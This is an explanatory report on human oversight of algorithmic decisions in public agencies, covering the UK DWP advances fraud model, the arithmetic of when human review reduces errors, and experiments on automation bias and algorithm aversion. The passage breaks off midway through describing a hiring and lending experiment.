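# Human oversight of algorithmic decisions and the pressures on those who decide

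## What does it mean for a person to oversee an algorithmic decision?

Public agencies use computer systems to help decide who receives a benefit, which defendants wait for trial in jail, and which families a child protection worker visits. Usually the system produces an algorithmic recommendation (a score, a flag, a ranking or a proposed decision), and an official decides what to do with it. The recommendation may come from a handful of fixed rules or from a statistical model that a computer has fitted to past cases (machine learning). Human oversight is a person's review of the output in an individual case, with the power to change the result. In institutional oversight, an agency, a regulator, a court or the public examines the system as a whole, before or during its use. Many laws and policies rely on human oversight to make algorithms acceptable in government, but the phrase covers arrangements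 that have little in common.

### One request, from data to appeal

The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot cover their bills while they wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the financial year 2024–25. DWP used to make every claimant attend a face-to-face appointment first, but now a machine learning model selects requests for staff to examine. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a DWP transparency record from December 2025, describes the steps a request goes through.

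When the claimant's details reach the model in real time, people have already shaped the result, because DWP trained the model on the outcomes of earlier requests and somebody chose those outcomes to train it on. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) illustrates why such choices matter with the example of a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applicants, using its own past admissions as examples. The earlier selectors had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their bias.

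The model uses the claim data to calculate the probability that the request is fraudulent. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, claimants whose risk score exceeds a threshold are flagged for review by DWP staff. People can also intervene by adjusting this threshold. Lowering it would lead staff to more fraud but also to more honest claimants, and raising it would do the reverse. DWP does not state the threshold in the record.

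The caseworker, whom most people have in mind when they speak of human oversight, then reviews all the relevant information and approves or declines the request. DWP does not show caseworkers the score or tell them that a model selected the case. It also mixes in some randomly chosen low-risk requests so that staff cannot assume every request they review is suspect. Researchers call a decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation an override, so a DWP caseworker who approves a flagged request is overriding the algorithm without knowing it.

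A claimant who gets a refusal can ask again, and the refusal does not automatically end the underlying claim to Universal Credit. The claimant can also appeal by the ordinary route, which brings in another person. DWP has no separate appeal process for cases that began with the model.

DWP says that a human always decides and that the model makes no automated decisions. That seems right for flagged requests, but in the same record DWP also mentions requests that are "approved automatically". A person therefore decides every refusal that starts with the model, but only some of the approvals. These refusals are few. According to Schofield (2025), *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs from the department's most senior civil servant, staff rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, directly saving less than £5 million.

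How much of this is automated depends on whether selecting a case counts as a decision. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and the minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that DWP uses no such model to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". A month later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Both statements can be true, but a claimant whom the model selects still has to go through a review that other claimants avoid.

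### Advice, approval, monitoring and complaint

Officials can stand in several different relations to an algorithm, and agencies often combine them.

A judge who receives a risk score with the rest of the file is deciding with advice. The American tool COMPAS, for instance, estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested within two years. The judge would have to decide anyway, and the score is one more factor to consider.

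Approving each output is a narrower job, in which a person must accept or change the result the system proposes. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an algorithm that Polish public employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined the support they received. Advisers had formal authority to override the category. If an adviser approves the category without assessing the case, that is rubber-stamping. Some scholars call the result "quasi-automation", because a person signs but the algorithm has in effect decided. Automation bias, the habit of following automated advice with too little scrutiny, can lead to rubber-stamping.

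Someone who monitors many outputs intervenes only when something looks wrong, rather than examining each one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983, in a passage that EDPS quotes, that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. But the operator cannot retrace every calculation in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. DWP's random sample of low-risk requests is a modest form of monitoring because it gives staff a chance to notice fraud that the model misses.

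In complaint-based review, an algorithm makes the first decision and a person reviews it only if somebody objects. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, observes that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to request a review. The reviewer also sees a skewed selection of cases, because people who are paid a benefit in error are unlikely to complain.

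DWP's caseworker makes a full decision on one file, as a judge does, but has no advice to weigh because the algorithm influences only which file the caseworker reviews. The role therefore doesn't fit any of these descriptions neatly.

### Rules, discretion and the street-level bureaucrat

The political scientist Michael Lipsky called caseworkers, judges, police officers and teachers "street-level bureaucrats", meaning public employees who apply policy to individuals and have discretion in doing so. Legislation states a policy in general terms, and its effect on a particular family depends a good deal on the official who handles the file.

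Lipsky saw an "essential paradox" in the work of frontline officials. They must treat everyone alike, which requires fixed rules, but also respond to individual circumstances, which sometimes requires departing from those rules. Suppose a benefits office refuses an advance to anyone whose address it cannot confirm. The rule is predictable and leaves little room for favouritism, but it also excludes a woman who left a violent partner last week and is sleeping at a friend's flat. If her caseworker makes an exception, the office meets her need, but her treatment then depends on who handles her case, and a less sympathetic caseworker may refuse the next woman in the same position. Green, who builds on Lipsky's account, stresses that there is no objective way to balance the two demands. The public asks for rules out of concern about biased or arbitrary officials, but then finds those rules inhuman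 and wants officials to use their judgment.

Algorithms work like rules. Given the same inputs, a finished model will generally return the same output, and it cannot consider facts missing from its data. Agencies adopt algorithms partly to limit officials' discretion. Human oversight restores some of that discretion, in the hope of combining the algorithm's consistency with the official's flexibility.

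An override that fits the decision to an unusual claimant also treats her differently from people with the same score, so it tailors the decision at the expense of consistency. The override rate, the share of recommendations that officials override, is therefore hard to interpret by itself. A rate of 30 percent could come from careful attention to individuals or from different habits in different offices. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) caution in *Humans in the Loop* that if reviewers adjust every case by default, the agency loses the benefit of treating like cases alike and much of the efficiency it bought the system for.

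### What the person is there to do

Crootof and two other American law professors argue that policymakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what that person should accomplish. They identify nine possible roles, including slowing a system down and preserving jobs. For decisions about individuals, the usual aims are catching errors, preventing discrimination, fitting the decision to the person, assigning responsibility and respecting dignity.

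The most obvious purpose of human oversight is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud without any human involvement, and a later audit found that 93 percent of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human reviewer had taken part. The reviewers probably caught many mistakes, although their cases may have differed from the others to begin with. Even so, review that leaves 44 percent of fraud findings wrong is a weak safeguard.

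A model may describe its training data accurately and still discriminate, because the data reflect bias in the world. A reviewer who reads one file at a time will struggle to see this, since the evidence lies in the pattern across thousands of files.

Fitting the decision to the person means correcting an output that is generally sound but wrong for that person. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a medical treatment's risk assuming blood transfusions are available. The estimate is useless for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient will adjust it.

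Responsibility partly means that somebody answers for the outcome. This is fair when the reviewer had the power, information, judgment and time to decide. Otherwise the reviewer may become what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest employee, who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision, while the people who designed, bought or deployed the system escape it.

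Dignity is the hardest aim to define. In the strong version of the argument, a serious decision about a person should come from another person, regardless of the quality of the result. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has dismissed this as "neo-Luddite". In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, a human reviewer matters because they make other things possible, such as hearing the claimant's side or giving reasons that the claimant can contest. But Crootof and colleagues also cite research in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, and they infer that a human presence could make a decision look more legitimate even if the reasons given are inaccurate.

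These aims diverge in practice, and the advances model is a good example. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering 2024–25, compares how often the model flagged different groups with how often staff then refused them.

| Group | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood of refusal once flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–65, relative to ages 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals, relative to UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 (no significant difference) |

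Caseworkers partly corrected the model's treatment of older claimants. The model flagged them nearly three times as often as the comparison group, but staff approved a larger share of the requests they reviewed. The review was less effective as a safeguard against unequal treatment. Staff refused flagged non-UK nationals about as often as flagged UK nationals, so non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to go through a review and then get their money. Caseworkers could not prevent this disparity, because the review had already taken place by the time they approved a request. The review typically delayed payment by one day, which is a short time but can matter to someone whose bills are due. DWP saw minimal concern of discrimination and undertook to retrain the model.

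Another weakness of the assessment is that DWP counts a flag as correct when the employee refuses the request. The employee who is supposed to catch the model's errors therefore also provides the measure of its accuracy, and a wrongful refusal would count as a correct flag.

The record on responsibility and dignity is also mixed. The caseworker can tell a claimant why the request failed and listen to an objection, but has no way to explain why the office picked this claimant and not a neighbour.

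Outside bodies can investigate that question further. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), from the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, reports that classified information from DWP satisfied the watchdog that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA closed the matter without further action. This institutional oversight drew on information about the model that nobody could get from reading individual files. The finding does not explain the figure of 2.27, because other details of a claim may correlate with nationality, and the public cannot inspect the evidence. In September 2026, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also published DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which concerns a newer assessment of the model's effectiveness.

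### What policies have asked for

Green tried to work out what governments meant when they called for human oversight. He gathered 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court cases about contested American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by the principle each one emphasised.

Twenty of the 41 documents, all of them laws or bills, restrict solely automated decisions or attach safeguards to them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is the best-known example, and legislators in countries including Brazil and Kenya adopted similar wording. A common safeguard is the right to have a person review a decision after a complaint. Fourteen documents stress that officials must keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, because their drafters had noticed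 that an agency could satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who does nothing.

Green's survey is dated and was not exhaustive. He published it in 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. The fourteen documents that stress discretion include all ten on American risk assessments, which Green chose because the tools were controversial. Their prominence may mainly show how agencies and vendors defend a tool that is being criticized. Green went on to argue that the evidence supports none of the three approaches.

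None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green draws three expectations from them. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how the system works and arrives at its output, and must consider everything relevant to the case without relying too heavily on that output.

These expectations can conflict. DWP's caseworker has the authority to disagree, and concealing the score is a sensible precaution against undue reliance on it. But the concealment also prevents the caseworker from understanding the system, or knowing that there is one. EDPS instead defines oversight as meaningful when active involvement improves the quality of the decisions. An agency using that standard would have to compare decisions made with and without the reviewer before it could call the review meaningful.

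## When does a human check reduce errors?

Walter argued in *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023), a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, that the law should require a comparison of results with and without human review for every high-risk use of AI. Reviewers can accept a wrong recommendation or override a right one, so whether review is worth having depends on how often they make each mistake.

### Corrections and new mistakes

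Take a yes/no decision, such as whether to pay an advance, and suppose for now that every case has a right answer. Let $e$ be the algorithm's error rate. The reviewer corrects a share $h$ of the algorithm's errors and spoils a share $f$ of its correct outputs. The final error rate combines the errors the reviewer missed with those the reviewer created:

$$e(1-h) + (1-e)f$$

Without review the error rate would be $e$, so review helps only if

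$$e \cdot h > (1-e) \cdot f$$

The left side is the share of all cases in which the reviewer corrects an error, and the right side is the share in which the reviewer introduces one. In a yes/no decision every override does one or the other, so the check reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

Suppose the algorithm decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong ($e$ = 10%). The reviewer corrects 40 percent of the errors and wrongly changes 10 percent of the correct outputs. The reviewer is four times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one, but there are nine times as many correct ones. The reviewer therefore fixes 40 errors and adds 90, so the total rises from 100 to 150. At that correction rate, the check would reduce errors only if the reviewer wrongly changed fewer than 40 of the 900 correct outputs, or about 4.4 percent.

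A better algorithm is harder to improve on. If the error rate is 2 percent, the same reviewer corrects 8 of the 20 errors but spoils 98 of the 980 correct outputs, which raises the total from 20 errors to 110. The break-even value of $f$ falls to about 0.8 percent. An agency can therefore make a useful reviewer harmful by upgrading its software. Someone who catches 40 percent of errors and spoils only 2 percent of correct outputs would cut the weaker algorithm's errors from 100 to 78, but raise the better one's from 20 to about 32. This assumes that $h$ and $f$ stay the same after the upgrade. They may not, and the remaining errors could well be harder to spot.

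Michigan's MIDAS system was at the other extreme. If 93 percent of an algorithm's accusations are wrong, even a reviewer who rejected them at random would reduce the number of errors.

When a decision has more than two possible answers, a reviewer who notices an error may still replace it with another wrong answer. In an online experiment by Walter and two co-authors, a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants notice the bias, but it did not improve participants' decisions on average.

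### When one mistake is worse than another

The formula gives all errors equal weight, but wrongly refusing someone money for food is usually worse than wrongly paying an advance. Suppose the algorithm's 100 errors are all wrongful refusals, and the reviewer's 90 mistakes all turn a justified refusal into a payment. The 40 corrections then outweigh the 90 mistakes if a wrongful refusal is more than 2.25 times as bad as a wrongful payment. If the reviewer instead refuses 90 people whom the algorithm would rightly have paid, every error is a wrongful refusal, and the review does more harm than good whatever weight wrongful refusals are given.

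In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) worked out such a threshold from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there decide whether to release an arrested person on a promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the person's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

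The researchers compared judges deciding alone with the algorithm's recommendation alone, varying the weight given to an unnecessary bail demand relative to a mistaken release. For missed court dates, judges did better if the unnecessary demand counted at least 1.63 times as much as the mistaken release. For arrests for violence, the threshold was 0.35, so judges did better even if a mistaken release was considered nearly three times as bad as unnecessary bail. Below these thresholds, the data did not show which was better, and the algorithm did not clearly do better at any ratio the researchers tried. They used interim data on 1,891 cases and presented the results as an illustration of their method.

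### Ability and readiness to intervene

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes studying people who oversee AI with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse detection tasks. The paper counts both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors, although somebody must first choose a standard of fairness.

Imagine that each output leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some errors look innocent and some sound outputs look odd. The reviewer intervenes when suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average suspicion of wrong outputs and that of right ones, so it measures the ability to tell good outputs from bad. The criterion, $c$, is the threshold and measures readiness to intervene. A reviewer who lowers it corrects more errors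 and also spoils more correct outputs. If suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong outputs, both quantities can be worked out from $h$ and $f$:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(h) + \Phi^{-1}(f)\right]$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The reviewer who catches 40 percent of errors and spoils 10 percent of correct outputs has a $d'$ of about 1.

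*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) includes the standard formula for the best threshold. In simplified form, the reviewer should intervene only when the evidence is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one:

$$\beta^* = \frac{1-e}{e} \times \frac{\text{cost of spoiling a correct output}}{\text{cost of missing an error}}$$

With equal costs, $\beta^*$ is 9 for an algorithm that errs in 10 percent of cases and 49 for one that errs in 2 percent. The table applies this to the 1,000 cases with 100 errors, for the original reviewer and for one with about twice the sensitivity. Numbers are rounded to whole cases.

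| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d'$ about 1, quick to intervene | 40 | 90 | 150 |
| $d'$ about 1, best threshold | 5 | 4 | 98 |
| $d'$ = 2, quick to intervene | 84 | 143 | 159 |
| $d'$ = 2, best threshold | 46 | 16 | 70 |

The less able reviewer can hardly help and does best by leaving nearly every decision alone. The more able reviewer can remove almost a third of the errors, but ends up with more errors than the less able one if both intervene too readily. Telling staff to be more critical changes only their threshold for intervening. Unless they also get better information or more skill, they may do more damage than before.

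An AI's recommendations can change how much evidence people need before they reach a decision, even if overall accuracy stays about the same. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others received a yes/no recommendation from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying that the theme was present. Participants who could explore the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as those working alone. Word puzzles differ greatly from benefit claims, and the experiment measured how people solved the puzzle rather than how well they caught the AI's errors. But if recommendations also led fraud investigators to need less evidence, they would make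 more false accusations, and a manager who looked only at accuracy would miss the change.

### What an override rate can tell an agency

An agency can easily count overrides, but it cannot tell from the count whether review is working. The reviewer in the first example overrides 130 of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 13 percent. Another reviewer with the same rate might correct all 100 errors and spoil 30 correct outputs, leaving 30 errors. A third might correct nothing and spoil 130 correct outputs, leaving 230 errors. A rate near zero could mean rubber-stamping, or a very good algorithm and a sensible reviewer.

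Dane County judges departed from the PSA recommendation in about 25 percent of cases when they saw it and disagreed with it in about 30 percent when they did not, so showing it brought decisions slightly closer to the algorithm. These rates don't measure whether the judges or the algorithm were right. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges who saw the recommendation departed from it about 52 percent of the time.

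In Dane County, most overrides were decisions to release someone for whom the algorithm had recommended bail, but in Utah nearly nine in ten were decisions to impose bail on someone the algorithm would have released. Researchers find overrides that impose bail the hardest to assess.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

If a judge keeps someone in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a 2025 paper, stresses that the problem extends well beyond criminal justice.

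D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls finding a gap in the evidence as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. When loan officers approved an application that the AI system would have refused, repayment records showed who was right, but when they refused one that the system would have approved, there was no loan and so no record. The lender could therefore see the mistakes that lost it money, but not those that harmed applicants who would have repaid. Benefit offices face the same gap when they refuse a claim. DWP gets round it by counting every refusal as a correct flag.

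The Utah outcome figures are easy to misread. Of the people whom both the judge and the PSA favoured releasing, 11.8 percent were arrested again within two years, compared with 14.8 percent of those on whom the judge imposed bail against the recommendation. This difference does not establish that the judges spotted extra risk, though they may have. Nobody knows what the second group would have done if released without bail, and some of them spent part of the two years in jail, where the study could not record a new offence.

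Imai and colleagues also question whether behaviour after release is the right test of a decision. Some people will offend whether or not a judge imposes bail, and bail may lead others to offend, for instance if they lose a job while in jail. So a correct prediction that someone will be arrested again doesn't show that bail would prevent the arrest.

A randomised trial can show whether judges make more or fewer errors with a recommendation, even though it can't show how many they make in total. A trial in Dane County randomly selected which cases came with a PSA recommendation, so both groups should contain about the same unknown proportion of people who would behave well if released. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Judges without the recommendation release 600 people who then stay out of trouble, and judges with it release 570. The recommendation must then have led judges to give bail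 unnecessarily to 30 more people. Researchers can observe the change in mistaken releases, and adding it to those 30 gives the change in total errors. Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judges' error rate.

The trial provides less evidence about what would happen if the algorithm decided alone. In 9.4 percent of the cases decided without the recommendation, the judge imposed bail although the algorithm favoured release, and each of those cases could count for or against the algorithm. If a formula from D'Amour is applied only to the cases decided without the recommendation, with both kinds of error weighted equally, the difference between the judges' error rate and the algorithm's could lie anywhere in a range almost 19 percentage points wide. Adding the cases in which judges saw the recommendation narrows that range. Most agencies have no trial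 of this kind, but they can plant test cases whose answers they already know.

### Does a person with an algorithm beat the better of the two?

Laboratory experiments can use tasks with known answers, so researchers can score the person, the algorithm and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in most human oversight.

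People and algorithms together did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Both results could occur if algorithms help people make better decisions, but people make some of a good algorithm's output worse.

The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. Two tasks from one research team show this pattern. Both used the same experimental design and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time.

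| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Participants introduced 40 more errors than they corrected per 1,000 hotel reviews, but corrected 170 more than they introduced per 1,000 bird pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. This hypothesis fits the signal detection account, in which a reviewer needs enough ability to tell the algorithm's good outputs from its bad ones.

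The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as they do in most public decisions. They gained 0.19 in tasks such as writing or drawing, though this gain could be due to chance. Results varied enormously between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers rather than experienced officials. The average therefore cannot predict the effect in a particular benefits office. That would require studies of judges and caseworkers at their jobs.

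Later research has mostly had similar results. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a 2026 paper on deciding whether two photographs show the same face, reviewed earlier studies and found none in which people with AI help were more accurate than the AI alone. In October 2026 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *AutoAnalysis*, a larger review covering only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on the 171 results for which the experimenters had also tested the AI alone.

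Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This could matter for how agencies design human oversight, since most of it has a person redo or approve the AI's whole decision. But the review treats the finding as exploratory, and AI agents selected its papers and extracted the numbers with only small human checks. The review also left out simple predictive models, so the 2024 figures remain the closer guide to the risk scores that many agencies use.

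## Why do people follow or ignore a machine's advice?

People can mishandle a machine's advice by accepting it when it is bad or rejecting it when it is good. Researchers in aviation and medicine have mostly worried about the first mistake, while management researchers have also studied the second. A public agency has to worry about both, because steps that reduce one can increase the other.

### Why people stop checking

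Automation bias, or too little scrutiny of automated advice, can develop without anyone deciding to trust the machine. For example, a caseworker whose software flags suspicious claims might read every claim in full in her first weeks and nearly always agree with the software. Because reading takes time and turns up little, she begins to skim the claims the software has passed, and after a few months she skims the flagged ones too.

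The software will eventually make a mistake, and the caseworker may follow it. If it passes a claim that contains a forged tenancy agreement, she may pay because nothing prompted her to look closely. Researchers call this an omission error. She makes a commission error if she acts on wrong advice despite the evidence in front of her. For example, the software might flag an honest claimant because of a large payment into his account, and she might refuse the claim even though a letter in the file explains the payment. According to Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen in *'Just like I thought'* (2023), AI recommendations are especially likely to cause commission errors. Omission errors are probably harder for an agency to discover, since few people go back to a case that nobody flagged.

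The idea is older than machine learning, and much of it appears in Bainbridge's 1983 warning about human monitors. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 by giving people automated aids that disagreed with other indicators. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) draw two causes from this research: people believe the machine is better than they are, and they are reluctant to do demanding mental work.

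Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review covered aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), it attributed automation bias to how people divide limited attention, and found that people skip checks most often when they have a lot else to think about. This account blames the caseworker less and is probably more useful. If software is right 98 times in 100, most checks are wasted effort, and it is reasonable to put less effort into them. But she cannot tell in advance which two claims need checking.

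### Anchoring, aversion and selective adherence

Suppose a risk tool rates a family 8 out of 10, and the social worker would have said 4 without it. If she writes down 8 without opening the file, that is automation bias. But she might read the file properly and still end up at 6, because the tool's score anchored her judgment.

Anchoring is the pull of a starting number on a later estimate. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. Presumably nobody thought the wheel's number was informative, so anchoring does not depend on trusting the source, and it can affect people who check carefully. A social worker who changes an estimate from 4 to 6 after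 seeing a machine's score may be anchored or may be giving a useful score some weight, and we cannot tell which from a single case.

She might also ignore the 8 and write down 4. If the tool predicts better than she does, this is algorithm aversion, which means discounting algorithmic advice even when following it would give better results. Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues found in 2015 that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

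Selective adherence is following advice mainly when it agrees with one's own beliefs or stereotypes. For example, a social worker accepts the tool's score of 8 for a family from a neighbourhood she distrusts, but overrides the same score for a similar family elsewhere. Her override rate could still look reasonable, and her prejudiced decisions would appear to be based on a calculation.

### A school board chooses between a score and a report

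Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested automation bias and selective adherence by asking participants to imagine they were on a Dutch school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, participants saw a short written assessment from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Some participants read that a machine learning algorithm had produced the score, and the rest read that consultants had. All read that the score was 95 percent accurate.

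The researchers arranged the material so that the scores and the written assessments conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written assessment, and in one version she had the best. Participants who dismissed her were therefore following the score despite the written assessments.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
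| Study 1: 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2: 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3: 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment. Citizens were about as likely to follow the algorithm as the consultants, but civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm. The experiments therefore found no automation bias, defined either as following an algorithm more readily than a person or as following it despite contrary evidence.

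But the experiment left out the stage at which automation bias usually starts. The written assessment was next to the score in the same small table, and participants made only one decision, so nobody could get used to a reliable system and stop reading the assessment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it is too soon to dismiss concerns about automation bias, because officials may defer more after long experience with systems that perform well.

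The citizens also showed no particular aversion to algorithms. Anyone who believed the 95 percent figure had a good reason to follow the score, but citizens ignored it just as often when it came from consultants. They seem to have preferred a description of a teacher to a bare number, whoever supplied the number. Only the civil servants distrusted the algorithm more than the consultants. They answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had used an algorithm that took nationality into account. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap narrowed to 6.9 against 8.8 percent and was no longer significant. That supports the view that the scandal caused the distrust, although people who follow such news may also differ in other ways.

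To test selective adherence, the second and third studies gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The analysis covered only participants of Dutch descent. In the second study, 12.3 percent dismissed her when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6 percent when she had the Dutch one. The difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042, against 0.083 two-sided), which weakens the evidence. The researchers had planned a one-sided test because they predicted the direction of the difference.

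The difference also came almost entirely from people advised by consultants. They dismissed the teacher in 12.9 percent of cases when the name was Moroccan and 6.2 percent when it was Dutch. People advised by the algorithm did so in 11.6 and 10.6 percent of cases. The contrast between the two groups could be chance, but even then the study offers little direct evidence that people follow *algorithms* selectively.

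Civil servants showed the opposite pattern, dismissing the teacher less often when she had the Moroccan name, by 5.0 to 8.3 percent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again attribute this mainly to the scandal. They also consider that civil servants may not have wanted to look prejudiced when answering a survey from a panel with government links.

### Which recommendations people override

Police officers have strong intuitions about their work, so they are a good group for studying disagreement with a machine. Selten and colleagues recruited 124 Dutch officers and described a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each scenario, officers had to help seal off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two locations. Its advice either matched or contradicted the officers' professional intuition,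 and it came with or without an explanation.

Selten and colleagues analysed 294 decisions and found that officers trusted and followed the advice that fitted their intuition. Explaining the advice had no effect on trust. They argue that officers may therefore catch faulty recommendations, but that a prejudiced officer will be hard to correct even with a fair system.

However, people can follow advice they already agree with without being influenced by it. An officer who already wanted to go to the station would have gone there without the AI, and such cases produce a high rate of agreement even if the system changes nobody's mind. It is more interesting to ask whether the same advice moves people further in one direction than in the other.

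Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to read about people who had been arrested and predict whether each would offend again, with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants relied on the score more when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Green and Chen called these "disparate interactions". The experiments did not compare the score with advice from a human expert, so they cannot show whether people would have used a colleague's advice differently.

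In laboratory studies, such scores have a modest total effect on people's predictions, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions. In one of these studies, by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people did not significantly change their decisions even when they learned that the algorithm was very accurate or when they could earn money by predicting correctly. But a modest average effect can still be unfair if it falls mostly on one group.

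People may also be least likely to correct the recommendations that most need it. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment with 292 people. Participants chose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another, equally accurate participant. Two-thirds chose the algorithm, and the share was 7 percentage points higher when participants could adjust its recommendation than when they had to accept it. Participants intervened least often with the least accurate recommendations, and their adjustments lowered accuracy.

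In this study, oversight reassured people but did not reduce errors, which is awkward for anyone who wants it to do both. Sele and Chugunova expect the balance to depend on how reliable the algorithm is, how much the monitor knows and whether the monitor can inspect the inputs. A benefits officer with the whole file has more information than a participant in an online prediction task.

### Hiring and lending with a fair or a discriminatory AI

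The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination, reported in Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to serve as applicants whose performance they could measure. Each person had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, a task that represented work. To represent repaying a bank, each also received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300 and chose how much to return.

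The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. In this experiment, the generic models were somewhat more accurate, at about 91 percent against 84.5 percent for the fair ones.

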